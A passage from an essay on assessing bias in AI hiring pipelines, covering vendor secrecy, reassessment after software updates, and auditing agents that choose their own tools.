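Some vendors will object that assessing whole pipelines catches harmless tools such as calendars and spellcheckers. The assessor can use the map to leave out any tool that passes on nothing about an applicant's merits. This is safer than leaving out any tool that can be replaced without changing anything, because that test would exclude each of the three agreeing benefits tools. Including a tool in the assessment needn't make its vendor a high-risk provider.

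Secrecy between vendors is a more serious obstacle. Replacement tests require only the outputs that pass between tools and permission to change them, not anyone's source code or training data. But a vendor could forbid such tests in its contract, or sell several tools as one product with no visible steps in between. New York City's hiring law lets vendors decline to take part in bias audits by citing trade secrets, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. The same paper cites research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports, though some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers.

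The paper also argues that no single organisation could see enough to audit an integrated system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed hiring pipeline, where the employer can at least send test applicants through every step. To trace causes as well, the employer should secure testing rights before it buys. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could examine anything that vendors won't show a customer.

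Pipelines also change after the test, as vendors update résumé parsers, retrain rankers and adjust thresholds between annual audits. The paper points out that regulators give no guidance on which changes require a new assessment. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical, but the company could keep a set of 50 seeded cases and run them through the software after every update. A sudden change in the results would justify a fuller test.

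Pipelines are hardest to assess when an AI agent chooses its own tools. An agent that picks one of four tools at each of five steps has 1,024 possible routes, most of which might never appear in a test of 200 cases. The operator can limit the agent to tested combinations of tools and check some conditions automatically. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites work on cars that verify the independence of their backup systems while running. A hiring system could similarly block a checking tool from running on the same language model as the summariser it checks, although two different models may still make the same mistakes.

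Auditing original files works whatever route the agent took, because the reviewer needs only the file and the outcome. If a pipeline never runs the same way twice, a regular random audit may be the only one of the four tests whose results stay current.
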